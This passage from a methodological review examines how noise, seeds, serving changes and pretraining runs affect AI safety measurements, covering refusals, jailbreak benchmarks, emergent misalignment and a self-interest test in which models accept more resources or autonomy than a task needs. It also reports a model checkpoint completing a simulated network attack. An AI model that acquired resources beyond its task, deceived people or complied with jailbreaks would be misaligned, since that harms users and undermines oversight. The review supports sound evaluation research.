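Five checkpoints are too few to put much trust in this estimate. Even if the true scores lay exactly on the line, sampling noise alone would produce a variance of at least 3.3 almost 5 percent of the time. The estimate also assumes a straight-line trend. If the model was stable for two checkpoints and then changed abruptly, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did after step 8, a line fits badly, and the poor fit looks like irregular movement. Neighbouring checkpoints may also deviate from the trend in the same direction, which would make them less informative than independent ones.

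Irregular movement and sampling noise both matter when a developer picks the checkpoint with the best safety score. If five checkpoints are equally safe and each score has a standard error of 1.1 points, the lowest of the five scores will be about 1.3 points below the true rate on average, because the developer has selected the luckiest result. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new responses would remove this bias.

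With only a few attempts per checkpoint, even a large difference may be due to chance. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the same attack in 6 of 10. It is not clear that the newer checkpoint was better at the task.

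*Fisher's exact test* can check this. It assumes that the two checkpoints are equally capable, takes the total of 9 completions in 20 attempts as given, and asks how chance would divide those completions between the two groups of ten. The probability that the older checkpoint gets k of them is

P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 3 this gives 0.15. The p-value adds up the probabilities of every division that is no more likely than the observed one. Here these are the divisions in which the older checkpoint gets 3 or fewer completions, or 6 or more, and their probabilities add up to 0.37. Two equally capable checkpoints would therefore produce a gap of at least this size in more than a third of such comparisons.

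These runs alone do not establish that the checkpoints differ or that they are equally capable. A 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated from the Wilson interval for each checkpoint, runs from −12 to +60 percentage points. With ten attempts each, the newer checkpoint would have needed nine completions for the p-value to fall below 0.05; eight would have given 0.07. Results on other tasks could still provide good evidence of an improvement.

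### Changes behind an unchanged service name

Users of a commercial model usually can't see its checkpoints. They send requests to a named service, and the provider decides which weights, settings and servers handle them. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) lists four possible causes when such a service seems to behave differently: updated weights, modified safety policies, changes to the serving system, or ordinary randomness. Providers rarely publish enough detail for an outsider to tell these apart.

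Anthropic described the third cause in a 2025 postmortem, which Chishti and colleagues summarise. Three faults affected Claude Sonnet 4 while the programming interface stayed the same. One sent up to 16 percent of requests to the wrong servers, and another inserted stray characters into the model's output. An evaluator who saw worse results during this period might have concluded that the company had retrained the model.

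A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from an average. Suppose a model normally complies with 20 percent of harmful requests, and a serving fault raises this to 30 percent for 16 percent of requests. The overall compliance rate is then 0.84 × 20 + 0.16 × 30 = 21.6 percent. This 1.6-point rise would be easy to mistake for sampling noise in a typical safety test, although the model would be considerably less safe for the affected users.

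Even a large change in a score can be misleading. Chishti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023. But code can fail to run directly because the model has added an explanation before it, so the fall may not mean that the model had become worse at programming. On safety, Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan objects that none of the studies of deployed models he reviewed states how small a change its method could reliably detect.

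### Measuring an unchanged model against itself

Kaplan proposes comparing a model with itself before claiming that it has drifted. He calls this comparison a *null test*. If two sets of responses come from the same weights, the true difference between them is zero, so the measured difference is an estimate of how much apparent drift noise alone can produce.

Kaplan's main test measures self-interest, which he defines as accepting more resources, access or autonomy than a task needs. It has 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and another language model classifies the answers. Kaplan tested 40 combinations of model, fine-tuning and settings, all based on Qwen3.5-9B or Llama 3.1 8B. Each combination answered all 180 prompts twice. The two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although nothing had changed between runs. The 95 percent intervals for the difference excluded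 zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Kaplan calculated these intervals by resampling whole questions, so the six paraphrases of a question counted as one cluster.

In the null test, the classifier relabelled 600 responses and gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time. Its inconsistency accounted for 2 to 16 percent of the variability in the main comparisons, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better classifier.

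From the standard error, Kaplan calculates the *minimum detectable drift*, the smallest change that the test would detect 80 percent of the time:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The factor of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and 0.84, for an 80 percent chance of detection. On self-interest, the smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 3 points for Qwen with step-by-step reasoning switched on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama, whose answers varied more. On the 35 harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so the 19-point fall in Llama's refusals was close to the limit. When a comparison shows no change, Kaplan reports how large a change the test could have missed.

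He also checked that the test detects drift. He fine-tuned Qwen on 6,000 medical answers, varied the share of harmful ones, and compared each version with one trained only on correct answers. With reasoning on, the version trained on 75 percent harmful answers gave acceptable answers on self-interest only 1.2 points less often, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights gave acceptable answers 30.4 points less often. A null test could not have revealed this, because it measures only the noise of the configuration under test.

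A change in settings can also look like a change in the weights. Kaplan tested the version trained only on correct answers with different limits on reasoning length. It gave acceptable answers 84.4 percent of the time without reasoning and 96.7 percent of the time with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. If a provider shortened a commercial model's default reasoning to save money, an outside evaluator could measure a drop of this size even though the weights had not changed.

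Applying the method to a commercial service would require a broader null test. Kaplan ran each pair of null samples under the same conditions, but he also found that an unmodified model could differ by up to about 3 points between server instances. Asking more questions would not remove that difference. An evaluator who compares a service in March and May therefore needs to repeat the measurements on several days and, if possible, on several servers. Otherwise the evaluator will underestimate the noise and mistake ordinary differences between servers for updates. Kaplan tested only two small open models and changed them himself by fine-tuning, so it is still unknown how well his method detects a provider's updates.

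### Recognising a changed model from its answers

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested commercial services in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Two of the paper's four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. The team collected responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. They then used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing, to estimate how each model would respond to each prompt, or item.

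If a safe response counts as a correct answer, the model's probability of giving one is

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability on the benchmark and b is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model responds safely half the time. The item's discrimination, a, determines how quickly the probability of a safe response changes with ability. For an item with a = 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty responds safely 88 percent of the time, and a model one unit below does so 12 percent of the time. The researchers estimate a and b from the responses of many models. They can then estimate another model's ability from a few well-chosen items.

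This lets an evaluator check a service regularly with little testing. The evaluator gives it a 40-item test and compares its estimated ability with an earlier estimate. If the difference is larger than expected by chance for such a test, the evaluator flags the service for investigation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated that this method would distinguish the two models on at least one benchmark in 99.5 percent of the 8,911 possible pairs among 134 models.

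That figure probably overstates how well the check would detect updates, because most of the pairs are unrelated models. Of the 41 pairs that the test could not distinguish, 24 were different snapshots or sizes of a model from the same developer, which are the pairs that most resemble an update. Changing the instructions can also shift the estimate while the weights stay the same. When the researchers told models to be as cautious as possible throughout a test, the estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 units. For an item with a discrimination of 1, this would raise the probability of a safe response from 50 to 84 percent.

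Models with the same ability or equal scores can still fail on different prompts. The 41 indistinguishable pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items across all the benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore also compare *response fingerprints*, which are a model's labels on a fixed set of items. They collected new responses from 16 services on 500 items each and matched them to stored responses from known models, correctly identifying 13 of 14 distinct models. The method also did not separate two catalogue entries that seemed to use the same weights.

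Fingerprints need a noise level too, since a service can give different results when a test is repeated, even at temperature zero. When the researchers repeated their tests, the median service got different labels on 2.8 percent of items on Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, and on 25 percent of items on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA judge compares each answer with reference answers and applies a cutoff, so a small change in wording can reverse the label.

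One service's labels changed on 33.6 percent of TruthfulQA items after two months. The researchers estimated from repeated sampling that chance would account for only 2.0 percent, so the service's behaviour had almost certainly changed. Compared with the typical 25 percent, the increase would have looked modest. The noise level has to be estimated from the same service, items and judge, because a general figure could have hidden this change or created false alarms elsewhere.

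A changed fingerprint does not show that a model has become less safe, because changes towards truthful and untruthful answers may cancel out. It also doesn't identify the cause. OpenRouter might have sent the requests to another provider, or the same provider might have started storing the weights at lower precision. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues claim only that their tests can show whether a service still behaves as it did before.

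### Comparing one release with the next

When a developer announces a new model under a new name, something has clearly changed, but it is much harder to say what caused a difference in safety. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models and later their four successors on the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of which included images. Each model answered each prompt once, and several people rated how harmful each answer was on a five-point scale.

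| Older and newer release | Attack success rate | Ratings of moderately harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15% → 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 6% → 8% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 53% → 43% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 27% |

Ford and colleagues call these changes in attack success alignment drift. Attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models, by 8 and 10 points, and less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models, by 7 and 5 points. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of these changes. If the prompts were independent, the standard error of each difference would be at most about 2.6 points, so only the Qwen change would be close to what chance could produce.

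The result for GPT depends on what counts as a successful attack. The success rates closely match the share of ratings above the lowest grade, "not at all harmful", so they include answers that raters considered only mildly harmful. Ratings of mild harm rose from 4 percent for GPT-4o to 14 percent for GPT-5, while ratings of moderate or greater harm fell slightly. Standard refusals made up 63 percent of the ratings for GPT-4o and less than 1 percent for GPT-5, which nearly always engaged with the request. Raters had to decide whether these longer answers were slightly harmful, and they agreed much less often than they had about GPT-4o.

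This makes the change of raters a serious problem. Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones. The statistical analysis includes 29 raters, so apparently nobody rated both. If the second group was quicker to call an answer mildly harmful, the newer models would look less safe even if their answers were equally harmful. However, a stricter group would normally raise the rates of all four newer models, and two of those rates fell. The comparison between families is therefore more reliable than the change within any one family, if the groups differed in the same way for every model.

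The size of the changes is also uncertain because the paper gives two sets of figures for the older models. The table of attack success rates gives GPT-4o 9 percent on prompts with images and 30 percent on text-only prompts, but the main text gives 6.7 and 4.3 percent. For Qwen VL Plus, the table gives 47 and 31 percent, and the main text gives 36 and 32 percent. With the main text's figures, Qwen's improvement disappears and GPT's decline becomes much larger.

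Even with consistent figures and the same raters, the study could only show that one release differs from another. Pixtral Large is a bigger model than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni is a different product from Qwen VL Plus. A successor may also differ in its pretraining data, safety training and the filters around it. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the differences to any of these, because they could only reach the models through the developers' services. With one model per generation, they also cannot tell whether a developer's new methods are less safe or one training run turned out worse by chance. They could at least settle the question about the raters by having a single group rate a mix of stored answers from both generations without knowing which model wrote which.

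## Fine-tuning runs that differ in seed, data or length

Someone who compares two commercial releases sees the result of only one training run for each. With an open model, researchers can repeat the fine-tuning and change only the seed, the data or the length of training. Each repetition takes about as much compute as the first run, so most studies use few seeds.

### What a fine-tuning seed changes

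Most of these studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a matrix of weights W, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here A has only r rows and B only r columns, with r often set to 32, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original, whatever the seed. The runs separate at the first step. Let G be the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would increase the training error fastest. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η then changes W′ by

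−η × (α / r)² × G × AᵀA

The factor AᵀA keeps only the part of G that lies along r random directions set by the seed. Two runs with different seeds therefore learn from different parts of G, even when they see the same examples.

The seed usually sets the order of the examples too. Fraser and colleagues train on 14,624 pairs of instructions and answers in batches of 64, which makes about 229 steps per epoch. Each step updates the weights produced by the previous steps, so an early difference affects every later step. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry on image understanding, the seed also controls dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Chang and colleagues vary only the order, so their seeds may produce less spread than seeds that also change the adapter.

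The finished models probably refuse differently because the training data doesn't determine what they should refuse. Fine-tuning reduces the error on the training answers, and Fraser and colleagues used versions of their datasets that contain no safety-related questions. Many sets of weights can fit such data about equally well, and nothing in the training favours those that preserve refusals.

If this is right, seeds should matter less for behaviour that the training targets directly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) offers some support. It compares two seeds for each of three safety-training recipes on the open model Qwen3-8B, trained for 12 epochs. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds. The rate of unnecessary refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, differed by up to 8.0 points. These are the largest gaps among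 35 comparisons, so the typical gap was smaller. Rates near zero have less room to vary, which may explain part of the contrast.

### The average effect and the spread between runs

The score of one fine-tuned model has four parts:

score = original model's score + average effect + run deviation + sampling noise

The average effect is the change in score that a fine-tuning procedure produces, averaged over all possible seeds. The run deviation is the difference between one seed's result and that average. A researcher who fine-tunes once and subtracts the original score from the new one gets the sum of the last three parts. Separating the average effect from the run deviation requires more runs.

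*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training the model to answer in a certain style raised its rate of stereotyped answers by 1.241, 0.565 and 0.663 percentage points under three seeds, a mean of 0.82 points with a standard deviation of 0.37. Evaluating one checkpoint again changed its rate by only 0.013 points, and evaluating it on another type of processor changed the rate by 0.098 points, so evaluation noise probably explains little of the spread between seeds.

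The standard error of the average effect is 0.37 / √3 = 0.21 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a 95 percent interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96, from −0.1 to 1.7 points. Because this interval includes zero, the runs do not quite establish that the style training raises stereotyping on average, even though all three moved in the same direction. A fourth run would have its own deviation from the average, so the 95 percent interval for its effect is wider, from −1.0 to 2.6 points. Both intervals assume that run deviations follow a normal distribution, which three runs are too few to confirm.

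### Five seeds on SORRY-Bench

Fraser and colleagues published the most detailed measurement of this spread for refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and on Alpaca, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions and answers. Training each of the four combinations with five seeds for five epochs produced 100 checkpoints, which they tested on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

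In all four combinations, fine-tuning on this harmless data substantially raised the share of unsafe requests that the models fulfilled. Earlier studies disagreed on whether longer training makes this worse. One found a small decrease in harmfulness between the first and fifth epochs, and another found a general increase. Here the score either rose with further epochs or stayed at the higher level. The average effect for these models was clearly an increase, although its size varied with the seed.

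In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled 73 percent of the requests under one seed and 82 percent under another. Fraser and colleagues attribute this gap to the seed, but they give the example while discussing temperature 0.7, where sampling noise also contributes. Sampling noise would be greatest if the model were equally likely to comply with every prompt. The standard deviation would then be √(0.775 × 0.225 / 440) = 2.0 points, and the highest and lowest scores from five evaluations of one unchanged model would differ by 9 points or more about 1 percent of the time.

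The 9-point gap is the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch at that temperature, so it is weaker evidence against chance than it seems. With the greatest possible sampling noise, at least one of 20 gaps would reach 9 points about a fifth of the time. Real sampling noise is smaller, because models treat many prompts the same way every time, so the seed very probably contributed to the gap. But 9 points overstates the typical difference between seeds.

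The bands in the paper's graphs run from the lowest to the highest of the five models and are not confidence intervals. A sixth run from the same procedure is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so it has a one in three chance of landing outside the band. The band has a 94 percent chance (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵) of containing the median of all possible runs. It tends to widen as researchers add runs, whereas a confidence interval for the average narrows.

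At temperature zero the software draws no random tokens, so differences between the five models come almost entirely from their weights. This isolates the seed's effect on each model's most likely response, which is not quite the same as its effect on compliance rates. If two runs would comply with a prompt 45 and 55 percent of the time when sampled, one can refuse and the other comply at temperature zero. To measure the spread at the temperature users get, researchers need to evaluate every run several times and subtract the sampling variance from the variance between runs.

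Fraser and colleagues repeated some evaluations at temperature 0.7, testing each original model and one fine-tuned version of it five times. The scores generally varied more after fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning made some near-certain refusals uncertain, and results vary most when a model is about equally likely to refuse or comply. One Llama model trained on Dolly received the same request for insults against Asian students twice. It reprimanded the user once and wrote xenophobic abuse the other time. Because scores vary more after fine-tuning, an error bar from the original model is too narrow for its fine-tuned versions.

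Temperature had a smaller effect. The Llama models fulfilled more requests on average at 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Fraser and colleagues warn that a researcher with a single Llama run might have concluded otherwise, because the bands for the two temperatures overlap. The overlap is weak evidence for this, since they tested the same five models at both temperatures. If the fulfillment rate rose by a similar amount in all five, any one of them would have shown the increase despite the overlap.

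To test whether the content of the training data causes the damage, they also had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers with five seeds for each dataset. These models fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than those trained on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer after one epoch than before fine-tuning, but slightly less safe by the end of training. The mechanics of fine-tuning, such as the adapter and the low-precision weights, therefore did little harm on their own.

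The effect of the new content is somewhat uncertain. Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but give the names that Meta and Mistral AI use for the versions without instruction tuning. If they started from those versions, part of the rise may come from models learning to follow requests in general rather than from losing safety training. Training on the model's own answers would teach it little about following instructions, so this explanation also fits the result.

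By contrast, the fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini were safer on average than the original, although the five seeds on Alpaca again gave widely spread scores. OpenAI's training log shows a check against its usage policies before the finished model becomes available, and Fraser and colleagues suspect there were further safety measures they could not see. They compared seeds only on Alpaca because a run there cost $17.42, compared with $37.95 on Dolly.

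### Variation between runs and the choice of test items

Most published error bars reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, compared that uncertainty with the variation between training runs. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek and trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the adapter's starting weights and the order of examples. Each model answered the same 1,000 questions at temperature zero, in a test of reasoning accuracy rather than safety.

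| Seed | Average score | Score on logic questions | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The standard deviation across seeds is 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the item-sampling error at ±3.4 points and describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95 percent margin, the standard deviation from item sampling is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds is about 2.5 times as large. But the estimate across seeds is very imprecise because it comes from only three runs. Its 95 percent interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, and at the lower end the ratio would be only 1.3.

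The results also look more like two similar runs and one failure than an even spread. If about a third of runs fail this way, a standard deviation describes the risk poorly, and a developer who trains twice has a 4 in 9 chance of seeing no failures. An occasional failed run would matter even more in safety training, but we cannot tell from this experiment whether refusals fail in the same way.

Other behaviour hardly changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, as they were trained to, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words. This is consistent with the idea that seeds matter less for behaviour the training targets, though Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that a measure already at its maximum has little room to vary. The spread on one benchmark therefore can't be used to estimate the spread on another, even for the same three models.

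Before this experiment, the two researchers had interpreted several differences between training datasets that were all smaller than the 7.7-point gap between seeds. They then withdrew five conclusions. But an effect smaller than the gap between seeds can still be real. They kept their finding of a 6.9-point difference between training recipes because they estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

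In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, an apparent benefit of more training data disappeared under new seeds. With the first seed, the error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 items. With three new seeds, the average error score stayed between 0.0397 and 0.0407 at every size.

### Emergent misalignment across seeds, models and datasets

Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Studies of it have compared many more models and datasets than studies of refusals, but have rarely used more than one seed. Schreiber and Goldstein, who used checkpoints to find when the problem appears during training, used two. The table gives the gap in alignment score (out of 10) between the secure-code and insecure-code versions of the five open models that became misaligned under at least one seed.

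| Model | Gap under seed 100 | Gap under seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The two seeds differ by 0.85 points on average, while the models' averages range from 0.67 to 3.74. Among these five models, the choice of model therefore mattered more than the seed. The comparison is rough because the other seven models are missing and each gap combines the variation of two training runs, one on secure code and one on insecure code.

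Schreiber and Goldstein call the last three models inconsistent, but a significant result under one seed and a non-significant one under the other does not establish that the seeds differ. Llama's gap may have been real under both seeds but too small to detect under one. Seed 200 also gave the larger gap for all five models. If the two seeds were interchangeable, all five would agree in direction only one time in 16. A possible reason is that each seed puts the training examples in the same order for every model and one order is more harmful, but two seeds are too few to test this.

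Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models on 13 datasets, with one run for each of the 104 combinations. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20 to 60 percent gives a Δ of 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, but their two models that became misaligned under both seeds each have more than 200 billion parameters, while the largest model here has 70 billion.

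The confidence intervals of Domingues and colleagues cover only the choice of test items, as they state, so the real uncertainty is greater. If, for example, Δ varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, a model's average over 13 datasets would have a standard error of 0.05 / √13 = 0.014 from the seed, and the difference between two models would have a standard error of 0.020. That equals the gap between Gemma-3-4B (0.217) and Qwen3-32B (0.197), which are distinct according to the published intervals. The gap of 0.259 between Ministral-3-14B and the second-ranked Llama-3.3-70B would be 13 times the standard error of the difference. The extremes of the ranking are therefore much more reliable than its middle.

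Even this calculation may be optimistic, because it assumes that the 13 runs deviate independently. Domingues and colleagues used a single seed throughout. If that seed gave a model the same starting adapter for every dataset, averaging over datasets would not remove the adapter's effect.

The same limit applies to their main finding, that models with equal overall misalignment can misbehave in different ways. They compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions that most earlier studies use. In the median pair, the behaviour that differed most differed by 0.28, compared with 0.07 when they tested the same model on different random samples of the items. The 0.07 doesn't include variation between training runs, so two runs of the same recipe might differ by more. Without a second seed, we cannot say how much of the 0.28 comes from the model and the data.

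A dataset's effect is just as hard to separate from chance variation between training runs when each dataset is used in only one run. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on three kinds of harmful advice. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8 percent of the time after training on medical advice, 34.5 percent after financial advice and 27.3 percent after extreme sports advice. With 1,344 responses per model, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the higher figure for finance. But each dataset had only one run, and all three runs used the same seed, so the difference could come from the financial data or from chance variation in training. The medical run was also longer, at 397 training steps against 337 for the other two.

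When training is not repeated with different seeds, finding the same pattern across datasets and models can partly make up for it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) and fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations. Misalignment spread more readily to new topics than to new tasks. For example, a model trained on harmful tutoring was much more misaligned on tutoring prompts of any topic than one trained on harmful critique. The paper reports the same pattern in models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. A single unusual run is therefore very unlikely to explain the pattern, although the size of any individual result remains uncertain.

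A dataset's form, such as the length of its answers, can also cause effects that seem to come from its content. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model's alignment, and the second round of harmful training did not undo this. However, the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of harmful training made the model misaligned again.

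Models can also differ because they have learned different amounts from the same data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment generally increased as the error on the training data fell. Even with the same number of epochs and the same learning rate, one model may learn more than another. Domingues and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B, where the adapter reached the attention components in only 16 of 64 layers.

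Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with various schedules for the learning rate. They looked for the largest case in which one run had learned the data better than another and was still less harmful, on a scale from 0 to 100. On general user questions, that difference depended heavily on how many questions they asked:

| Questions | Largest difference |
|---|---|
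| 24 | 18.8 points |
| 50 | 10.2 points |
| 100 | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 4.1 points |

Each model answered every question 50 times, so random token choices contributed little to the differences between runs. More likely, the runs failed on different questions, and these differences cancelled out as more questions were added. Studies that rely on the usual eight questions can therefore greatly overstate how much two runs differ in general. The experiment varied the schedule but not the seed, so it does not directly measure the effect of changing the seed.

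*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds but reports only the mean unless it notes otherwise. Averaging improves the estimate of the average effect but hides how much the results vary between seeds. To estimate how much of the total variance comes from the seed, an experiment needs several runs from each of several base models, with every result kept separate, as in Chang and colleagues' nested experiment.

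## Lineage: what models inherit from a pretraining run, its data and their family

Repeatedly fine-tuning one base model doesn't show how a different pretraining run would have changed the results. Chang and colleagues therefore tested whether two models pretrained separately on the same data, and then given the same safety training, fail on the same jailbreaks. They found much less agreement between such models than between two fine-tuned copies of one base model.

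### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

Chang and colleagues started from 75 of DataDecide's one-billion-parameter base models, each trained on 100 billion tokens of text, with three models for each of 25 recipes. They put every base model through the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which gave 150 models. In this training, the models first learned from 866,138 example conversations, of which 110,800 dealt with safety, and then learned to favour the better of two answers in 378,301 pairs.

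The test consisted of 3,212 jailbreaks, of which 1,212 came from the benchmark HarmBench and the rest from a collection called WildJailbreak. Each HarmBench prompt places one of 300 harmful requests inside one of 91 reusable templates. Chang and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped heavily with the training data, because a model might have memorised how to answer them. The 150 models each gave 20 responses to every prompt, about 9.6 million in total.

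To compare two models, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the models' vulnerability profiles, which measures whether the models fail on the same prompts, regardless of how often they fail. The correlation is 1 if the two models' non-refusal rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. Adding 10 points to all of one model's rates wouldn't change it.

### Correcting a correlation for sampling noise

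Even two profiles of the same model would not correlate perfectly, because each rate comes from only 20 responses. Chang and colleagues removed this noise with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a × ρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation between models a and b. The reliability ρ of each model is the correlation we would expect between its profile and a second profile from 20 new responses. To estimate it without collecting more responses, they split each model's 20 responses into two sets of ten and correlated the two resulting profiles. Profiles from ten responses are noisier than profiles from 20, so they adjusted the result with the Spearman–Brown formula:

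ρ = 2 × r_half / (1 + r_half)

If the two half-profiles correlate at 0.896, for example, the reliability is 0.945, which is typical of the 12 models that Chang and colleagues trained on their main recipe, a web corpus called DCLM-Baseline. Among these models, the uncorrected correlation averaged 0.930 for two copies of one base model and 0.767 for copies of different base models. Dividing by the reliability raises these averages to about 0.98 and 0.81. Most of the disagreement between copies of one base model was therefore sampling noise, while most of the disagreement between pretraining runs was real.

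The correction can be checked on models that should behave identically. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of these 12 models with the same seeds and divided the work among the processors differently. The weights came out slightly different, but the corrected correlation between each model and its repeat averaged 0.9999.

### Pretraining runs matter more than pretraining data

| What two models have in common | Mean corrected correlation | Range across pairs |
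|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 0.966 to 0.994 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 0.716 to 0.857 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.456 to 0.863 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The run's effect was therefore 5.4 times the data's (95 percent interval 4.0 to 7.2), although Chang and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that the data would matter at least as much as the run. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order by correlation for all 25 recipes.

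The correlation of 0.779 between models with no common pretraining is high partly because all the models had the same safety training and some jailbreaks are stronger than others against any model. Chang and colleagues could remove this shared part because the HarmBench prompts combine the same templates and requests in many ways. For each model, they estimated how well each template works and how hard each request is to refuse, and subtracted both from the non-refusal rates. The remainder reflects how the model reacts to a particular combination of template and request. These remainders still correlated at 0.946 between copies of one base model, compared with 0.421 between models from different runs of one recipe and 0.365 between models from different recipes.

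The small effect of the data may partly reflect which recipes DataDecide contains. The 25 recipes come from five groups of source datasets, and many are the same corpus with a different filter or one component removed. The most unusual recipe kept the top 3 percent of documents as ranked by a classifier. Models trained on it correlated at 0.794 across pretraining runs but at only 0.647 with models trained on other recipes. That difference of 0.146 is close to the 0.179 drop in correlation from a new run on the same recipe, so the effect of a radical change in the data may not be small. In the scores from the study's main judge, the data also affects how often a model fails more than which prompts it fails on.

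### Repeating a run with the same seed

Two copies of one base model share both their weights and their pretraining seed. To find out which of these makes them alike, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed. The new runs started from the same initial weights as the original and read the data in the same order. In a separate test on identical processors, two runs with the same seed differed after the first training step, because of the rounding differences that also affect text generation. By the end of pretraining, the distance between the weights of a same-seed rerun and those of the original was 94 percent of the distance between the original and a run with a different seed.

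With this recipe, models from runs with the same seed correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for copies of one base model. Repeating the seed therefore closed only about 18 percent of the gap between different seeds and copies of one base model. Even this small benefit is uncertain, because Chang and colleagues repeated only one seed and the 0.814 average comes from three pairs of base models whose own averages range from 0.793 to 0.833.

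One additional run shared only its initial weights with the original, and another shared only its data order. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. The two reruns on the same machines correlated at 0.851 with each other, so new hardware does not explain the low agreement either. Two fine-tuned models therefore fail on the same prompts because they start from the same base model weights. A developer who loses a base model cannot recover its vulnerabilities by running the same code with the same seed.

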